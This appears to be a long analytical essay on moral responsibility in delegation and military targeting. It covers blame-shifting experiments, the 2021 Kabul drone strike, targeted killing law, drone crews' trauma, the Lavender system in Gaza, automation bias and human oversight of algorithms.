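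People may delegate to avoid punishment as well as shame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied the motive of avoiding punishment with groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take away up to seven points from anyone in the group.

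When the second player made the unfair choice, the students punished mainly that player and almost spared the one who had delegated. First players seem to have anticipated this, because they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it wasn't. About 40% of second players chose unfairly, so before any punishment a first player who delegated could expect:

0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points

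Delegating was the most profitable choice. It earned more than the 5 points from being fair, while being unfair directly brought 9 points but also the punishment. Delegating remained the most profitable choice when students played ten rounds, and they did not learn to punish delegators more.

In another version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. Delegators escaped some of the blame, but less than when they delegated to a person, even though the risk they imposed on the others was about the same. The students apparently thought that a second person who freely chose to be unfair took over much of the blame in a way that a die couldn't.

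It is reasonable to blame a delegate who provides an unfair result, but the delegate and the delegator who hoped for that result can both be fully responsible, as with the pool owner and his lifeguard. Delegating can shift blame even onto someone who had no real choice. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) describes experiments in which a delegate could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People punished the delegator less than someone who acted directly, and they punished the powerless delegate more. This is hard to defend, because the delegator had ruled out a fair outcome by delegating. The delegate is in much the same position as the operator in a moral crumple zone.

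Blame-shifting can also backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott found that when a spokesperson announced someone else's unfair decision, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way spokespersons delivered the news. The decision-maker had delegated only the announcement, and recipients may resent someone who keeps the power to decide but avoids facing them.

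### Whether a machine takes the blame

If a machine resembles Bartling and Fischbacher's die more than their second player, people who delegate to it should keep more of the blame. Several recent experiments suggest that they do. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants read about two team members who shared responsibility for a morally serious task. They assigned more of the responsibility to the human when the other member was an AI than when both were human, although the tasks were identical. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes stories in which one party tells another to make money and the second decides to hack into banks. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more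 to blame. These experiments measured opinions about imaginary events, whereas the Zurich students paid to punish real people.

People may also object more to unfairness that comes through a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged unfair offers of money less appropriate from a language model acting for someone than from a human. But they didn't judge it any more appropriate for a machine than for a human to reject an unfair offer.

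*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found no sign that people resent delegation to a machine as such. Participants dealt with a language model that made a partner's decisions, either because it had been randomly assigned to do so or because the partner had chosen to delegate. They scored 0.55 on an index of generous and cooperative behaviour when the assignment was random and 0.53 when the partner had chosen it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had seen delegation as a way of dodging responsibility, we would expect them to treat partners worse for choosing it. They also generally considered delegation appropriate when it was done openly.

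Machines can improve how people behave towards each other. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when participants delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The same article mentions research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with another person. These findings are compatible because the machine in Cohn's research replaced the person whom participants would otherwise have had to deceive, while in the group game it acted for participants who had a common interest in cooperating.

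## Drone strikes ordered and flown by people at a distance

On 29 August 2021 the American military fired a missile from a drone at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People chose the car, followed it for eight hours and fired at it themselves, whereas participants in the cheating experiments could delegate the lie to a program. The case therefore shows what physical distance does when nobody delegates the decision to a machine.

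### Eight hours over Kabul

The United States was evacuating people through Kabul airport. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. Intelligence reports warned of more attacks and repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later described the day in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K. A team in Qatar, known as a strike cell, interpreted the drones' video.

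| Local time | What the cameras showed | What the strike cell made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men in a white Corolla stopped at the compound and took a bag from a third | The car fitted the warnings, and the airport attacker had used a computer bag |
| 11:19 a.m. | Three men unloaded bags and jugs at another compound | This seemed to match a new report of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies |
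| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men loaded the trunk | They were loading explosives |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man walked up to it | The car could reach the airport in moments, and the man was an accomplice |

The missile hit at 4:53. The strike cell chose that moment because the car had stopped. Although the cell believed there were no bystanders, it set the missile to explode inside the car to protect any who might be there.

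The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International, which had an office in the second compound. New York Times reporters found that the jugs held water and that one of his errands that morning was to fetch a laptop for the group's local director. The courtyard was part of his home. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021), the missile also killed three of his children, a cousin and five younger children, one aged two.

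In its first statement, U.S. Central Command (2021) said it had eliminated an imminent threat and cited "significant secondary explosions" from the car. Its investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published its findings.

### How watching confirmed the mistake

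The Secretary of Defense then ordered a second investigation by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom were directly involved in the strike. His public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), accepts that those involved sincerely believed the car was a threat. It attributes the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

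Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the strike cell began with a 5% chance that the car belonged to a bomber, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then saw five things, the bag, the passengers, the jugs, the loaded trunk and the stop near the airport, and treated each as twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else:

new odds = 1/19 × 2⁵ = 32/19, or a chance of about 63%

If an aid worker was just as likely as a bomber to do each of these things, the chance should have stayed at 5%. Watching for longer would have made the mistake worse by supplying more ambiguous events to count. The same assumption lay behind all five observations, so they were not the separate checks they appeared to be, and their errors were correlated even without software.

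McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, since the team had followed the car for eight hours. At the same briefing he said that the team had no time to study the driver's normal pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours of following a car may not be enough to find out who drives it. But those hours are a poor defence of the strike if the team still knew too little about the driver.

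According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said also found that the teams supporting the strike cell could add context only through a chat program. A careful study of the footage afterwards, without the pressure of the operation, showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Said recommended giving someone on each strike team the job of challenging its conclusions. He thought better communication might have raised more doubts on the day, though perhaps not enough to prevent the strike.

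### Killing without trial

The strike cell believed it was stopping an attack that might be minutes away. The United States planned many other drone strikes well in advance, against people whose names were on a list or whose behaviour fitted the profile of a militant. Critics call some of these strikes executions because a government decides that a particular person should die, then kills him without charge, trial or a chance to surrender.

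Soldiers don't normally need a trial before they shoot an enemy, because they are stopping him from fighting rather than punishing him. "Execution" is therefore a fair description only where that justification is missing. Philip Alston, the independent expert appointed by the United Nations to examine such killings, made much the same distinction in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010). As Fisher (2010) reports, Alston accepted that targeted killing may be lawful in an armed conflict, against fighters or civilians who directly take part in the fighting. But he objected that states were increasingly using it far from any battlefield, where the law allows killing only to protect life and only when lesser measures, such as an arrest, would not work. He also complained that the CIA kept its criteria secret, so outsiders could not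 check whether it followed the law.

Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, answered for the United States in the same year that a state fighting an armed conflict or legitimately defending itself does not have to offer its targets any legal process before attacking them. This is right as a general rule, but it applies to a strike only if the target really was a fighter or was about to attack.

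The case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen, shows how hard it can be to establish whether a drone strike is justified self-defence. In 2010 his father asked a court to stop the government from killing him. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the killing would be lawful, and a drone strike killed al-Awlaki the following year. Government lawyers had argued that he was planning attacks and that capturing him was not feasible. They may have been right, but no court tested their evidence while he was alive. In a paper that leaked in 2013, the Justice Department maintained that a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Under that definition, self-defence could justify killing almost anyone whom officials expect to attack one day.

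In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq. Callamard, who by then held Alston's former post, examined the strike later that year in *Use of armed drones for targeted killings*. According to the International Bar Association's *UN report*, she called it an arbitrary killing for which the United States was responsible, and the first time a state had used an armed drone against a senior official of another state on a third state's territory. She based her legal finding on the evidence the United States had released by then. In a reply that appears in The Iran Primer's *UN*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called her conclusions "spurious" and described the strike as self-defence after an escalating series of attacks by Iran and its allied militias. Those attacks are some evidence that more would follow, but they don't establish that Soleimani was about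 to launch one. Without evidence of that, it is hard to tell whether the strike was self-defence or revenge.

None of this depends on the drone. Alston wrote that a missile from a drone raises the same legal question as a soldier's gun, and a sniper on a roof could carry out the same execution. But distance does make it harder to catch mistakes, which is another purpose of trials. Ahmadi could easily have explained the jugs to a soldier at a checkpoint, who would have taken some risk by stopping him to ask, but the drone crew had no way to ask him.

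### Whether distance makes killing easier

Alston also feared that people who kill by remote control might develop a "PlayStation mentality", a phrase that Truthdig's *U.N. Official* took from the BBC. The theory behind this fear comes largely from *On Killing* (1995), by Dave Grossman, a former American army officer who taught psychology. Grossman argued that most people strongly resist killing another person, but that this resistance weakens with distance and is much lower for a bomber crew than for someone using a knife. He defined "maximum range" as a range at which killers can't see individual victims without a device such as a remote camera, a definition that covers drone crews. At that range, he had found nobody who had refused to kill or been traumatised by killing.

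Grossman is more confident about the resistance to killing than his evidence justifies. He relied heavily on the army historian S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in battle. Later historians found little evidence that Marshall had counted how many men fired.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s are better evidence that closeness matters. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65% of participants gave the highest shock. The figure fell to 40% when the victim sat in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Each version had only 40 participants, but the trend is clear.

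Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2004 that a computer interface can also act as a "moral buffer", separating people from the effects of their actions and letting them feel less accountable. She criticised military planning software that came with a cheerful cartoon helper like those in office programs. She is more concerned about software that recommends targets, because operators can then tell themselves that the computer decided.

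The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied in 2013 that a drone's cameras can bring the victim closer again. A bomber crew in 1944 saw a city from above and flew home, whereas a drone crew may watch one man for weeks, see him with his children, and keep watching him after the missile lands. This fits Milgram's results quite well, since his participants were never more than a room away from the victim, and his experiments varied how much of the victim they could see and feel.

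The Kabul strike suggests a limit to Coeckelbergh's reply. Ahmadi was on camera for most of a working day, and the strike cell still saw him only as a suspect. Aerial video shows where a man goes and what he carries, but not his reasons for doing so.

### What drone crews feel afterwards

Brandon Bryant, a former drone camera operator, told GQ magazine in 2013 that he had watched a man bleed to death after a strike. On the infrared picture, the man's body cooled until it was the same colour as the ground. Bryant was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. His case is evidence against Grossman's claim about maximum range, which implies that drone crews should suffer no trauma from killing.

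In 2014 Wayne Chappelle and colleagues published a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, 4.3% of whom reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers found this rate lower than the 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment, but higher than the rate of less than 1% in the drone operators' medical records.

In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. The records probably understate these problems in both groups, because pilots who report them can lose permission to fly. The gap between Chappelle's survey and the medical records also suggests underreporting.

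These results are hard to reconcile with Grossman's claim that killing at maximum range causes no trauma. Drone crews face almost no physical danger, so fear for their own lives can't explain their symptoms as it might explain an infantry soldier's. But the 4.3% figure doesn't measure guilt, because some of the symptoms may come from seeing other people's violence, and Air Force surveys have traced much of the crews' stress to long hours and changing shifts.

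The studies also don't show whether distance makes it easier to fire, since a pilot could fire readily and still be distressed later. Milgram's results give some reason to think it does, and the surveys of drone crews can't show otherwise, because those crews had already followed their orders. How distressed pilots are afterwards doesn't change their responsibility for a strike.

### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

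The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that an army has a duty to use a drone instead of a crewed aircraft when the drone can do the same work, because it is wrong to order people to take a deadly risk that does nothing to help achieve a good aim. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends a soldier to defuse a bomb when a robot could do it just as well has wronged the soldier.

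His conclusion applies only if the military action is justified and the drone is no worse than a crewed plane at sparing civilians, so it can't excuse a strike that would have been wrong from one. He also did not extend it to weapons that select their own targets. Within those limits it is persuasive, because nobody benefits from a pilot's needless death.

The main objection is that leaders will use force more often when it puts none of their own people at risk. Suppose a government would order five commando raids a year, each killing two bystanders. A drone strike would kill one bystander, but because it risks no soldiers, the government orders 20. As with shared hiring software, the new method passes the parity test each time, but the total harm increases, here from 10 bystander deaths a year to 20. Whether the change is bad overall depends on what the 15 additional strikes achieved.

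There is some sign that the lower risk to American lives has led to more strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President George W. Bush and 563 under President Obama, most of them by drones. However, armed drones also became more numerous and capable in those years, and the government's view of the threat changed, so the count isn't enough to establish how many strikes happened because of the lower risk.

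Even if politicians use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe, that is a poor reason to put soldiers in danger. The same reasoning would count against body armour, and a soldier could fairly object to being put at risk to restrain her government. It would be better to restrain governments in other ways, such as requiring legislators to approve the use of force or officials to publish the number of civilians killed. The United States began requiring annual figures for strikes outside its war zones in 2016 and dropped the requirement in 2019.

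### Who answered for the Kabul strike

In September 2021, McKenzie said that he was "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". In November, Said reported no violation of law and left any discipline to the chain of command. He told journalists that the strike had been "an honest mistake" and that the strike cell's conclusion was "not unreasonable" given its information (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, asked two generals for recommendations, including McKenzie, who had already claimed full responsibility. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that neither general proposed disciplining anyone and that Austin agreed.

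Said may have been right about the people on duty, since a reasonable mistake is a good excuse for the person who makes it. But that doesn't explain why they had so little information. More senior people were responsible for a system in which support teams could contribute only by chat and nobody had the job of doubting the target. If the strike cell did its best under bad procedures, the people who set those procedures should be examined next, just as Uber was responsible for more than its operator's lapse. PBS reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, ruled out poor leadership as well as negligence. Outsiders can't easily test that judgement because the full report is classified.

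The survivors have had little redress. The government promised to compensate Ahmadi's relatives and to bring them and his co-workers to the United States. Martinez (2022) reported in *Most relatives of deadly Kabul drone strike victims still not in US* that 133 of them were still outside the country a year after the strike. Two of Ahmadi's brothers had reached the United States with their families by May 2023, but their lawyers were still discussing the compensation, according to The Intercept (2023).

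People chose the car, judged the courtyard clear and fired, and the military knows who they were, so the strike left no responsibility gap. The decision was still theirs, even though they were thousands of kilometres away. If no one answered for the deaths, that was because the commanders whose procedures had failed also judged the failure.

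## Lavender and human approval of machine-chosen targets

The strike cell in Kabul followed one car for eight hours before it fired. In Gaza two years later, according to Israeli intelligence officers, it could take about 20 seconds to approve the bombing of a man whom a program called Lavender had picked out. They say Lavender was a decision-support system that in practice made the decisions. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. If the officers are right, human approval can be a very weak safeguard, and someone is responsible for making it so weak.

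### What the officers reported

The journalist Yuval Abraham published the officers' account in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of his investigation. His six sources had all served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had used AI to find targets. They were anonymous, so outsiders can't question them or check where they served.

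They said that the army used to bomb only senior commanders in their homes, but decided after the attack to extend this to every member of Hamas's military wing. It didn't know who most of the junior members were. Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

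Four of the sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. One, a senior officer called B., said this was a peak and that the number depended on the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. The sources said the army let officers rely on the list about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas.

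From then on, the sources said, nobody had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the voice was a man's, because Hamas's military wing has no women in its ranks. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target went home. One source said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five after the first week and later rose again.

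One source, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with an approval given two weeks into the war, or with another source's claim that everyone Lavender had marked was entered into the tracking programs some weeks later. The two sources may have served in different units, but their disagreement makes it harder to say how many people the army attacked because Lavender had marked them.

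### What the military says

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. In a longer description, published later and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) rejects as "completely false" reports that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully.

| | Officers' account | IDF's account |
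|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people and marks them as targets | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Who identifies a target | The program, with a check that the person is male | A trained analyst who examines the evidence independently, subject to an intelligence officer's approval |
| Who decides to strike | Officers working under a sweeping approval of the list | An operational commander, who also considers legal and humanitarian factors |
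| How many civilians may die | A fixed number for each rank of militant | No fixed number, because commanders assess each strike separately and reject any with excessive expected harm |
| Which bombs | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Whatever suits the target, with precision-guided bombs in a clear majority of strikes |

The IDF adds that its tools reduce mistakes, that Hamas hides among civilians, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

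Much of this describes what the rules require, whereas the officers describe what people did, so both could be true if officers ignored the rules. But the claim that no system tries to predict who is a militant is harder to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Abraham obtained on film, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Still, he was speaking for the military before the war and had no apparent reason to invent such a tool.

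### What later reporting confirmed or disputed

The best independent check is a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Two said the army had normally required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people with no confirmation, and another source said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male.

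But the Post also reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, a related tool that Sylvia (2025) describes as marking fixed targets such as buildings. The 20-second figure may therefore apply only to one part of the army at one time.

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported a limit of 20 civilian deaths for each strike. According to Country News, the IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that its methods were lawful. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

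The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper in June 2026 concluding that the use of Lavender systematically violated international law. In a September interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), they said they had relied on investigative journalism, particularly Abraham's. Their paper is useful as legal analysis, but it isn't independent evidence of the facts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warned in 2024 that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems. No outside investigator is known to have had that access since.

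### What a 10% error rate means

If a tenth of the names on the list were wrong, the number of people wrongly marked would be:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

This estimate is less precise than it looks. If the sample contained 400 names, chance alone would allow from about 2,600 to 4,800 mistakes. The sample also covered only one threshold, and a lower threshold adds people who resemble militants less. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and lowering it adds 17,000, 30% of them wrongly. The list would then contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%.

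The 10% figure also depends on what counted as an error. The staff who checked the sample reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. B. said that at lower thresholds the program marked police officers and civil defence workers. If the checkers counted such people as correct, the army had no right to attack more than 10% of the people on the list. However, any analysts who spent hours on a name would have removed some of the mistakes.

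Even a program that very rarely misclassifies a civilian can produce a list like this. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 mistakes would be fewer than two for every thousand people. Some people were at greater risk than others, because the program, according to the sources, confused militants with their relatives, people of the same name, and anyone who now used a militant's old phone.

None of these figures is a number of deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and some strikes missed their targets. Most of the civilians who died may have been near a man whom the program had identified correctly. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 homes, that 100 of the targets are innocent, and that each strike kills the target and five other civilians:

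| Who dies | Number |
|---|---|
| Militants | 900 |
| Men marked by mistake | 100 |
| Civilians near those men | 500 |
| Civilians near militants | 4,500 |

A perfectly accurate program would have spared 600 of the 5,100 civilians, about 12%. The other 4,500 died because someone decided that killing a junior militant was worth five civilian lives. With numbers like these, making the program more accurate would save far fewer people than lowering the limit on civilian deaths.

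That limit allowed up to 15 civilian deaths per target, so the actual number could be lower. Woodcock and Rehak's calculation that 100 targets meant at least 1,500 civilian deaths assumes an average of at least 15 per target. The same calculation for the whole list would give 555,000 deaths, about twelve times the 45,000 that Gaza's health authorities had counted when the Post published its investigation.

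B. defended the program with a version of the parity argument, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right about that soldier, but the comparison assumes that soldiers would have chosen as many targets without the program. The army's former chief of staff said that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel found 100 a day, over 700 times as many. Without software like this, soldiers couldn't have examined 37,000 people, and most of those people would never have become targets. As with drones, a method that looks acceptable when each strike is judged alone can increase the total harm by making many more strikes possible.

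### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because a machine gave no warning, or follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. People approving targets face the second risk. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in two experiments with more than 500 people, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally and decide whether to fire a missile. They could change their minds after a robot gave its assessment.

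The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they usually reversed their decision, doing so about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones, no better than chance. The researchers had shown them pictures of dead and injured civilians beforehand so that they would take the task seriously, and had told them that the robot could be wrong.

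Changing your mind isn't always a mistake. If a participant is right 70% of the time, the robot is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then after a disagreement:

chance that the participant was right = 0.7(1 − a) / [0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a]

If the robot is also right 70% of the time, it has a 50% chance of being right when it disagrees with the participant, so switching makes sense only if the robot is more accurate. Participants had no evidence that it was, but an officer who had heard that Lavender was 90% accurate had some reason to defer to it. If he is right 70% of the time and doubts a target, the formula gives about a 21% chance that the man is innocent. The program is still probably right, but a one in five chance of bombing the wrong family is ample reason to stop. Automation bias is especially dangerous when people consider only who is more likely to be right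 and forget how much harm a mistake would do.

Experience with AI helps, but a little can make people rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. If officers are similar, a short course on a targeting program could make them trust it more without teaching them when it fails.

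Expertise in the task itself isn't complete protection either. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. None of these studies tested officers in a war, who have more training than most participants but also more fear, fatigue and anger.

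### When approval makes a bad system acceptable

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He was writing about civilian government, but his argument fits the Lavender case well:

1. People usually can't correct an algorithm's mistakes reliably, even when a rule tells them to.
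2. Governments nevertheless cite human oversight as a reason to consider an algorithm safe.
3. Oversight rules therefore help governments to adopt flawed algorithms without fixing them.
4. When an algorithm does harm, those who built and chose it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.
5. Therefore, an agency should have to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that its overseers can do what the agency expects of them.

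Premise 1 is too pessimistic as a general rule. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with a program found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But they could see the scans and had years of training in reading them, whereas an officer who hears a few seconds of a man's voice has almost nothing to judge by.

A weak check can be better than none, as someone might reply to Green, but that depends on whether the government would use the program without it. Suppose the program makes 100 serious mistakes a month and a reviewer catches ten. If the government would have used the program anyway, the reviewer prevents ten mistakes. But if the government could get the program approved only by promising human review, the promise leads to 90 mistakes that would not otherwise have happened.

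The Israeli army was apparently so eager for targets that it might well have used Lavender without any review. Human approval is still central to its public defence of the program, as Green would expect. That approval may also have reassured the officers. B. said the machine acted "coldly" and that this made it easier, which suggests he felt morally distant from a decision that was officially his.

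The evidence is weaker for premise 4, which describes a moral crumple zone. Nobody is known to have been punished for approving a wrong name from Lavender's list. So far the army has been able to answer its critics by pointing to the officers who approve the names, but those officers have not had to take the blame.

Green also wants the public to review an agency's case for an algorithm before the agency adopts it. An army can't publish its intelligence methods in wartime, but it could show error rates and tests of its reviewers to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

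### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must give overseers the training and authority they need.

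The 20-second check would fail nearly all of these requirements, but the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties for high-risk civilian systems aren't in force yet either, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A soldier approving a target is still bound by the laws of war, which require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But "feasible" is open to interpretation, and an army can argue that it had no time to check further.

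A weakness of Article 14 is that making overseers aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments knew that the robot could be wrong and followed it anyway.

### What a real review needs

Reviewers need time, but it does not help unless they also have independent information. According to B., the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. An officer could have listened to the new user's voice for an hour and learned only that he was male. To catch the mistake, the officer needed evidence from another source about who was using the phone.

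The same point applies to adding more reviewers. The IDF describes three people who should stand between a suggestion and a strike: an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander. If each independently caught half of the remaining mistakes, they would reduce 3,700 wrong names to about 460:

3,700 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 460

If all three trusted the same score, they would catch none of its errors. The Post reported that senior commanders weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they couldn't know when to be more careful.

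A reviewer must also have the authority to refuse a target, and the refusal must affect the outcome. If officers lower the threshold whenever they run out of targets, rejecting one man may only lead them to bomb another with a lower score, who is more likely to be a civilian. One of Abraham's sources said that after a cancelled attack, officers moved on to the next name. To protect anyone under those conditions, a reviewer would need the power to reduce the number of strikes as well as remove names.

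Finally, someone has to record how often reviewers reject a name. An officer who reviews 50 names a day from a list with 10% errors should find about five mistakes a day. If he rejects none for a week, either the list is much better than the army's own sample suggested or he isn't really checking. Commanders could also add names they know to be wrong, as airport security services do with fake images of weapons, and see how many the reviewers catch.

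Records of what happened after a strike are just as important. A later +972 investigation alleges that the army recorded everyone it killed on the software's recommendation as a terrorist, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile summary from Turkey's state broadcaster. If so, those records can't show how often the program was wrong.

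### The commander who sets the pace

One of Abraham's sources defended the quick checks by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target. That is a good excuse when the target is about to fire a rocket, but a much weaker one when he is a junior militant asleep at home, even if he might fight the next day.

The army may also have had more time than this suggests. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 working hours a day, so spending an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 15 days. It would have taken longer in practice because they also had to vet buildings. Still, whoever demanded more targets chose how fast to bomb, and that choice limited the checks to 20 seconds.

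A commander who makes that choice knowing the error rate can foresee that innocent people will die, even if he can't say which ones. He also controls the threshold, the number of reviewers and the limit on civilian deaths. The officer at the screen can only approve or reject each name, and having just 20 seconds to do so may fairly excuse him for missing an error. The commander is therefore usually more responsible for the overall pattern of deaths.

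The officer is still partly to blame. B. said he had "zero added value" as a human, so he knew he was vouching for a check he hadn't made. He could have complained or refused to take part, even if someone else would have replaced him. Senior commanders also didn't make every decision about pace. Another source said that when attacks slowed down, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, and only later realized how serious that decision was.

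An opinion piece that Formosa Deportiva republished in 2026 calls for commanders to be held accountable "when junior officers fall short". This misplaces the commanders' fault if Abraham's sources are right, because the junior officers were following the protocol, and the commanders would be at fault for the protocol itself. If the IDF's account of its rules is right, any officer who approved a name in 20 seconds broke a clear order to examine the evidence, and his commanders were at fault for failing to notice.

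Deciding between these accounts would require seeing the orders, the thresholds and the approval records. In August 2026 Israel's military lawyers published their first war-crimes report since the attack of 7 October. According to Common Dreams' *Opening ‘Worthless’ Criminal Probes, IDF Admits Massacring 5-Year-Old Hind Rajab and Family*, it covers more than 150 investigations of particular killings, such as soldiers firing on a family's car. Such investigations can catch an officer who broke the rules but can easily miss a commander whose rules left no time for a proper check.

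## The 2026 Zaporizhzhia strike and responsibility for autonomous weapons

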